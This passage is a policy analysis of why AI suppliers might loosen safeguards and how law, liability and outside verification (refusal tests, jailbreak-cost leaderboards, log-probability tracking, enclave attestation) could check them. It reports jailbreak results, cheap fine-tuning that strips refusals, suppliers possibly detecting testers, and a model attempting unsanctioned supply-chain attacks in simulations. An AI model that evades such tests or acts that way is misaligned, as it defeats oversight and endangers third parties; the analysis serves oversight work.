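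Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense for safeguards. A broad exemption could let suppliers divide up permissive contracts, as in the game where they take turns being loose, and call it safety cooperation. Guidance could instead make clear that suppliers may share ways of detecting misuse but must decide separately whom to serve. Suppliers could then share information with less legal risk, but they still couldn't promise each other much. A law avoids this problem because companies that obey the same statute haven't made an agreement with each other.

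### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes loosening safeguards more expensive but leaves companies to decide which requests to refuse. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Liability could matter most when strangers bear the harm. In that version of the game, each company earned 3 a week when both were strict and 2.8 when both were loose. If lawsuits cost each loose company an average of 0.8 a week, loosening alone earns 4.2 instead of 5, and loosening together earns 2 instead of 2.8. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, both companies then still have reason to stay strict if loosening takes up to 60 weeks to detect, compared with 9 weeks without the lawsuits.

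But the victim has to find out which model helped, and someone who loses money to a fraudulent email can rarely do that. Developers can also argue that the criminal, not the software, caused the loss.

The details of a liability rule determine whether it affects refusals. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills now before Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That clearly fits an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems on its own initiative. It fits less well when a user asks for attack software and the model supplies it, since the model has done what the user wanted. A developer could therefore reduce its liability by controlling its agents better, even if its models refused fewer requests from people.

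### What European law requires

Unlike voluntary declarations, the European Union's AI Act (2024) legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

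The law's 2025 code of practice gives examples of safeguards, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users. Signatories must make their safeguards robust against deliberate attempts to defeat them, taking into account how they release the model. The duty to reduce risk lasts for the model's whole life, so it still applies if a supplier loosens a filter after launch.

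The law doesn't set a refusal rate or list the requests a model must decline. The code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale harmful manipulation. A company decides how much of each risk is acceptable and has to justify that level to the Commission's AI Office. It could relax its rules on erotica or medical questions without raising any of these four risks, but to relax its rules on hacking or biology, it would have to show that the remaining risk was still acceptable.

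The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expected looser safeguards to raise its profits by much more than that might risk the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market, which such a company would find harder to ignore.

The AI Act leaves two large gaps. It doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. It also does little about people who remove safeguards from published models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Even O'Brien and colleagues' unusually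 long fine-tuning attack used far less than that. The duties therefore stay with the developer who published the weights.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI is lighter. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives legal force to promises that were once voluntary. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, and the maximum penalty is small next to a $200 million military contract.

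### Three bills in the US Congress

Congress has not passed an equivalent law, but its members have put forward three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
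|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | A model needs approval before release | Yes, and models must meet them |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Effect on stronger state laws | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place | Leaves them in place |

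The SAFE AI Act comes closest to setting a minimum standard for safeguards. The government could, for example, require a model to withstand attempts to get help with a biological weapon, regardless of what competing models allow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could demand more. Violations would carry civil penalties. The bill would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, but that would not stop a supplier from loosening the safeguards on a model it already sells.

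Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a mostly voluntary system in which developers can submit their most advanced models for federal review before release (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Schiff's MONITOR bill, introduced on 3 December, would turn this into a licensing system with compulsory approval.

Approval before release works better for capabilities than for filters, which can be changed soon afterwards. A supplier could win approval with strict safeguards and relax them once customers complained, unless its licence required it to keep them or to seek approval for any significant loosening. The SAFE AI Act's pre-deployment tests have the same weakness, although evaluators working inside a company would be more likely to notice a later change.

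FRONTIER would rely more on openness. The original version, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also aimed to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national rules. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Without binding standards, its audits would mostly show whether a company had kept its own promises, but they would carry more weight than the audits in the White House Accord because the bill includes the power to block a dangerous model.

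None of the bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately. Published models have recently trailed the best hosted ones by about four to eight months, so models with the abilities that worry legislators today could be free to download well before the standards apply.

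### Limits on military AI

A law on commercial models can't do much to stop a government that wants looser safeguards. Congress could instead restrict what the military does with AI. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

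If Congress prohibited a use of AI, every "any lawful use" clause would exclude it at once, and suppliers could no longer win contracts by permitting it or lose them by refusing it. The law would also answer the government's best argument against Anthropic, which is that elected officials, not a company, should decide which uses are allowed. Enforcement would be harder, because much of the work is classified and the Department would interpret terms such as "mass surveillance" itself.

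The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised publicly in January 2023, currently allows autonomous weapons and mostly sets a process for approving them. The weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

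NSPM-11 gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to revise the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public.

### What rival states might accept

Governments face the same temptation as companies to loosen safeguards. A state that keeps people in charge of every strike may fear that this will make it lose a war to an enemy whose weapons react faster.

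On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding, so the agreement does not yet set a minimum standard that a state could breach. Even a strong treaty on weapons might not cover surveillance, intelligence analysis and software that recommends targets for a person to approve, which are the uses armed forces most want language models for.

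The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, so it could presumably accept principles close to its own directive. Russia has also resisted binding rules. China has been more willing to discuss a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies want a weapon they can't stop, so China could support such a ban without giving up much.

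Agreement is easiest where neither side expects to gain by cheating. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries might also agree to test military AI before using it, since an unreliable system endangers the side that uses it. NSPM-11 already calls for testing, and the Chinese military researchers whom Cheung and Lau studied have asked for more of it.

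A promise to keep a human in control of ordinary weapons is much harder to verify. The same drone could wait for an operator's approval during an inspection and attack without it after a software update. Such an update would be the military equivalent of loosening an AI model's filter, and rivals might not detect it until a war. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other read its weapons software. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for its drone efforts to be running by October 2027, a year before the UN's experts have to finish.

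### Objections to a legal floor

Some critics fear that safeguard rules would protect the largest companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford auditors, filters and government evaluators, but a start-up may not be able to. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to limit this problem by varying its duties with the size of the developer. That protects small firms, but it also means a small developer could publish a very capable model under lighter duties.

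Large companies could also shape the rules in their own favour. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Hashim is right, the greater danger is that incumbents will get weak rules that prevent better ones, rather than that they will demand strict rules to keep others out.

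A badly written floor could also make over-refusal hard to undo. If a regulator required models to refuse at least 90% of the biology prompts in some test, a supplier could comply by refusing nearly everything, and would then need permission to stop refusing students. A better rule would limit how often dangerous requests succeed and leave the supplier free to answer everything else. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would both meet such a limit on the riskiest prompts in *RefusalBench*, and Opus 4.5 could then win customers by refusing fewer harmless ones.

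Strict rules for hosted models may also send people to uncensored ones. Legally requiring safeguards against erotica or scam emails, which small uncensored models already write, would therefore burden suppliers and protect hardly anyone. Requiring them against the most dangerous help with hacking or biology makes more sense, but it would delay misuse by only months unless the law also covers developers who publish the weights of comparable models. That would severely restrict those developers. Since people can remove trained refusals cheaply, a developer might be able to comply only by leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model or by not publishing the weights.

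## How outsiders could check that safeguards are still there

A rule that limits how often dangerous requests succeed is of little use unless someone other than the supplier can count the successes. Rival suppliers also need that count so they can detect loosened safeguards sooner. How much an outsider can count depends on how the supplier delivers the model.

| How the model is supplied | What needs checking | What an outsider can see today |
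|---|---|---|
| Public hosted model | Whether the model and its filters still stop what they stopped last month | Its answers to any request, but not the weights, filters or instructions behind them |
| Vetted access | The same, plus who gets in and on what grounds | The published entry rules, and little else without an approved account |
| Published weights | What the model refuses as published, and how easily fine-tuning removes that | The whole file, but not who runs it or what they have changed |
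| Classified network | Whether the approved model, filters and limits are the ones in use | Official statements and an occasional released record |

*CertClaim* (2026), a study of AI coding services, notes that classical methods of verifying a model need either the supplier's cooperation or access to the model itself, and that customers have neither. Customers can still send requests and study the answers, which makes the public hosted model the easiest of the four to monitor.

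If a supplier limits access to vetted users, a tester could apply under an invented identity to see how carefully the supplier checks applicants, though its approval records would stay private.

A published file never changes, so a tester needs to examine it only once. But each host chooses its own filters, so the safeguards users encounter vary. CAISI warned that its results for GLM-5.2 might not match those from Z.ai's own service.

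### Repeating a refusal test

The simplest check on a public model is to send it dangerous requests regularly and count how many it declines. The counts are comparable only if the tester keeps everything the same except the supplier's product.

1. The tester writes a pool of several thousand requests and pairs each dangerous one with a harmless one on the same subject.
2. For each round, the tester draws a fresh random sample and keeps the rest secret. A supplier can read every request that reaches its computers, so it could train a model to refuse the used ones and relax on everything else.
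3. The tester sends the sample from ordinary customer accounts at the default settings, and records the date and the model's name.
4. A grader sorts the answers by a fixed written rule, which has to settle awkward cases such as a vague partial answer. If the grader is another AI model, it should be a stored copy that nobody updates. Otherwise a change in the grader will look like a change in the product.
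5. The tester repeats all this after every announced update, and on random dates in between, because suppliers don't announce every change.

A fresh sample may happen to be easier to refuse than the last one. To check, the tester can run both samples on an old open-weight model stored on its own computer. That model can't have changed, so if it refuses one sample more often, the samples differ.

### How many requests a test needs

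Suppose a model refused 95% of dangerous requests last month and the tester wants to notice a fall to 90%. Some variation is luck. A common standard is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate really has fallen that far. The number of requests needed on each occasion is then

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

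where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.95, 0.90 and 0.925, the two terms in the large bracket come to 0.730 and 0.312. Their sum squared is 1.086, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 435 requests.

| Change in refusal rate | Requests needed on each occasion |
|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | 76 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,213 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,319 |

CAISI put 30 malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2. That was enough to show that the model refuses most such requests, but a test that small would usually miss a five-point change in the refusal rate.

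The requests also have to be independent. Asking 87 questions five times each produces 435 answers, but a model that refuses a question once will usually refuse it again. If the correlation between repeats is 0.8, those 435 answers provide only about as much information as 104 independent ones.

A tester needs fewer questions if they ask the same ones both times, because differences between questions then cancel out. *RefusalBench* did this with its 141 biology prompts. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three answers out of about 700 changed in each direction, leaving the number of refusals unchanged. With Opus 4.7, every prompt that changed switched to a refusal. When every change goes the same way, about 160 matched questions are enough to detect a five-point shift. But the supplier has already seen the repeated questions, so a tester should mix old questions with new ones.

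A weekly test at 5% significance would produce two or three false alarms a year for each model. About half would wrongly suggest that safeguards had been loosened, and a rival that believed one of these might loosen its own in response. Repeating the test before announcing a result would remove nearly all the false alarms. If the two rounds are independent, it would also lower the chance of catching a real five-point fall on the first attempt from 80% to 64%, which seems acceptable when another test is due the following week.

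### How an average refusal rate can mislead

A model may refuse most dangerous requests only because it refuses too many requests in general, including harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that accounts for this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. The index covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, so a supplier could relax its rules on political subjects without changing its model's score.

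The overall refusal rate can also barely change while one safeguard weakens sharply. Suppose a test covers 20 subjects equally and refusals on one of them, such as biology, fall from 95% to 70%. The overall rate drops by 1.25 points, which a test of 435 requests would probably miss, although 36 requests about biology would be enough to catch the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a real case in which two models were fine-tuned on partly harmful medical advice, and the change was so concentrated that a single overall score would have missed it.

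*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested two GPT-4-series models that refused more than 94% of the time overall, but about a third of the prompts they had refused got through under at least one small rewording that kept the meaning. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that hosted models rank differently when an attacker can send several messages instead of one. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, but their finding is unsurprising because real attackers don't stop after one message.

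The supplier might also treat testers differently from everyone else. Volkswagen did this for years with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI supplier could recognise a tester's account, or the style of the test requests, and apply a stricter filter. Testers can make this harder by using many ordinary accounts, but a supplier that watches for misuse may close accounts that send hundreds of dangerous requests. A law could protect registered testers' accounts from closure, but registration would identify the testers to the supplier.

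### What government testers add

Robustness tests measure how much work it takes to get past a model's safeguards, while refusal tests mostly measure how the model responds to direct harmful requests. Government institutes have the specialists to run robustness tests well.

The UK's AI Security Institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the work has become harder. Computer Weekly reports that the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said that biological misuse took about five hours of work to unlock and other harmful content about ten minutes. He also said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. A model's general ability explained only about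 a tenth of the variation in resistance, so strong safeguards seem to depend mainly on how much engineering a company puts into them.

FAR.AI, which is independent of government, measures robustness by how much it would cost to get past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every subject tested. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a fairly unskilled attacker, and FAR.AI describes the results as a floor, not a certificate of safety.

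A price like this would be worth tracking over time. If it fell from $14,000 to $500 between two monthly tests, rivals and regulators would know that something had changed, even if the plain refusal rate had stayed at 99%. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, offers a similar measure, the gap between a model's results with and without an attack, scored by the same graders. Both measures need to be paired with tests on harmless requests to catch over-refusal.

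Governments don't provide a regular public check of this kind. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had tested more than 30 models but had mostly shared the results within government and with the companies. In May 2026, leading American companies agreed to submit models to the US government before release, but *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the administration did not disclose the terms.

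Government testers sometimes deliberately use a version of a model that the public will never see. For UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute tested OpenAI's model with its cybersecurity filters off to see what it would attempt when nothing stopped it. That is a sensible way to study a model's behaviour, but it provides almost no evidence about the filters. CAISI handled this well when it tested GLM-5.2's American competitors, switching their filters off to measure ability and on to measure safeguards.

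### Developers testing each other

Rival developers have the skill to find a loosened safeguard and a commercial reason to look. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Both relaxed some of their external filters, so the tests measured the models more than the products customers were using. Anthropic later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as well, though Z.ai had not asked it to.

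When a company tests a rival's safeguards, its results need checking, because it can choose the tests that make the rival look worst. Publishing the grading rule and letting a neutral tester rerun a sample of the tests would solve much of this problem. The harder problem is that a company may copy a rival's looser filter instead of exposing it, especially if customers and regulators don't punish lax safeguards.

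### Proving which model gave the answer

Every test so far applies only to the version of the model that the tester used. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a supplier could substitute under the same name, including a smaller model, a compressed copy or a fine-tuned one.

Outsiders can use a cryptographic fingerprint to check whether published weights have been changed. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different string. Anyone who downloads the model can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the developer's. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes an automatic gate that checks a model's signatures and records of origin, where they exist, before an organisation lets the file into its systems.

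Outsiders can't calculate a fingerprint for a hosted model, but they can look for signs that it has changed. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some suppliers will return the highest few. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted services and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly for harmless reasons, so the test compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps.

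In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months of monitoring, it flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. All but three of these involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 services. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Chauvin and colleagues put the cost at 14 cents a year per model, so a tester could run this constantly and start a full refusal test whenever it raised an alarm. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a site that gives access to hundreds of models, return the probabilities. A tester also couldn't tell from an alarm whether the supplier had changed a safeguard or only its software. And the method would miss changes to a separate filter, because a filter against weapons questions lets the letter "x" through whether it is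 strict or loose.

Detecting a substitution from text alone is harder, because honest suppliers run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish a substitute from a change of settings by measuring how unlikely each reply would be from the claimed model. A change of settings shifts all the replies together, while a substitute produces individual replies that remain unusual. Evaluating the method required nearly 144,000 responses.

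### Secure hardware and audits inside it

A supplier that wants outsiders to trust its claims can offer stronger proof. Some chips contain a secure enclave, a sealed area whose contents the computer's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip can use a secret key from the manufacturer to sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded, and anyone can check the signature.

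*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect a safety test to the model that customers later use. The supplier sends its encrypted weights into an enclave and the auditor sends encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the weights and the test. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer sends a request, an enclave loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the one in the log, and the reply comes with a signature that ties it to the audited weights.

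Another design proves that a particular filter ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an open-source filter and an AI agent together inside an enclave. The system detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the reply or the proof.

| Work | What it establishes | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
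| Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | A test score belongs to particular weights | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip | Prototype with a compressed 8-billion-parameter model |
| Jin and colleagues (2026) | A named filter ran before the reply | 25% to 38% slower; a server at 18.5 times the hourly price | Prototype on a commercial cloud |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026) | How much Nvidia's secure mode slows a model | 1% to 3% if well configured, 30% to 40% if not | Commercial hardware; security not tested |
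| OpenMined (undated) | Testers and developer can keep their secrets from each other | Not stated | Pilots on one of Google's smaller models |

Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of ordinary processing, but their own prices imply about 48 times once the enclave is included. Most of that cost came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, because the enclave they used didn't support graphics chips. Newer hardware removes much of it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used Nvidia's B200 chips and measured the small slowdown shown in the table. They work for a confidential computing company and did not count the time that attestation takes, but cost no longer looks like the main obstacle.

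A bigger problem is that the audit is only as reliable as the chip's manufacturer. The supplier also usually has the chips in its own building, where it could try to tamper with them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia did not claim its secure mode could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the closest thing yet to a real audit. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, helped the research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the answers. However, the tests ran in enclaves (hardware-protected areas of a computer) on Google's own cloud, so the testers depended on that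 hardware to keep their data hidden from Google.

### What a fingerprint of the weights misses

Two services can run identical weights and refuse very different requests, because their filters and standing instructions can differ. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover either. If Anthropic made Fable's biology filter less sensitive, the model's fingerprint would stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which Grok's behaviour on X changed without authorisation or by mistake, and all three involved its instructions.

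Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the old certificate doesn't cover the new version. Developers can also store the effects of fine-tuning in a small extra file and load it alongside the original model, whose fingerprint still matches. Even harmless updates alter a fingerprint, so a supplier that updates its model every week would need a weekly audit or leave customers with an expired one.

A useful certificate would have to cover the weights, any extra files, the instructions, each filter with its settings, and the rule for routing requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says there has been little research on whether outsiders could reliably detect changes to instructions or filters through a public service. Checking those parts depends on the supplier's cooperation even more than checking the weights does.

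Proving that a filter ran doesn't prove that it works. The open-source safety filter that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. Their method also requires the filter's code to be public, which lets a dishonest developer practise getting round it. A supplier of a leading model would probably prefer to show its filter to an auditor in private and publish only its fingerprint.

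All these proofs also rely on somebody wanting to check them. A customer who pays for a large model has a reason to make sure it isn't a cheaper one, but a customer who wanted a loosened model and received it won't complain. Attestation can prove that an auditor's request reached the strict version, but a supplier would have to account for all its servers to prove that no looser version is running for anybody else.

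### Models on classified networks

None of the public tests can be run on a model on a classified network, and the dispute over OpenAI's contract showed that even official records can leave a contract's terms in doubt. Anyone checking such a model needs security clearance and a right of access.

An inspector with a security clearance could check that the fingerprints of the weights, filters and instructions match those of the versions officials approved, then test the live system with secret questions. Unlike EdgeRunner's benchmark, those questions would have to include some that the model should refuse. NSPM-11 requires suppliers to get approval for material changes, so there should be a record of those changes that an inspector could read. That record may not include changes the Department makes itself.

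The supplier's cleared staff could do some of this, and OpenAI says its own cleared staff stay involved. But such staff work for a company that wants to keep the contract. Independent testers with clearance would be better suited, and they could publish limited findings without revealing operations. For example, an enemy would learn almost nothing from a statement that the model still refuses at least 95% of requests for mass surveillance of Americans.

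Members of Congress can ask for classified contracts, question officials in closed hearings and withhold money. But a contract would not show them how the model behaves, and they would need technical staff to find that out.

The Defense Department's inspector general has investigators inside the Department and broad legal access to its records, but the office's independence is limited. The defence secretary can block an investigation on national security grounds, although Congress must then be notified, and Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025. An inspector general is better suited to finding out whether officials broke a written rule than to deciding what a model should refuse, so someone has to write the rule first.

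Inspection between rival states would be much harder. A list of what a military model will and won't do reveals how an army plans to fight, and an inspector who can question the model might discover weaknesses in it. Each side would also distrust the other's hardware. China and the United States, for example, would be unlikely to accept signatures from each other's chips.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already run, but none was rated adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, gave five the same rating and was more cautious about the other two, so the finding about states is unlikely to be too pessimistic.

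### Why training is easier to verify

Proposals for AI treaties often focus on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Compute is easier to verify, at least between parties who don't trust each other. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count chips and read power meters, and hardware could log the work.

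Loosening a safeguard leaves much less evidence than training a model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a training run that reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours. The long fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 34 chip-hours. If a leading model needed a thousand times as much, the attack would still use only about half a percent of the computing needed for that training run. Switching off a filter takes no extra computing. Ansari points out that the existing compute thresholds all apply to training, and that none creates a duty when somebody uses the model.

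The public hosted model is an exception. Anyone with an account can test its refusals, though nobody outside the company can watch its next training run. Outsiders can therefore sample the behaviour of a public product quite well, but they can't show that a looser copy isn't running somewhere else. Even finding an undeclared server wouldn't show that safeguards had been loosened, because it might be running a loosened model, a strict one or unrelated software, whereas an undeclared training cluster would itself be evidence that a state had broken a treaty on compute.
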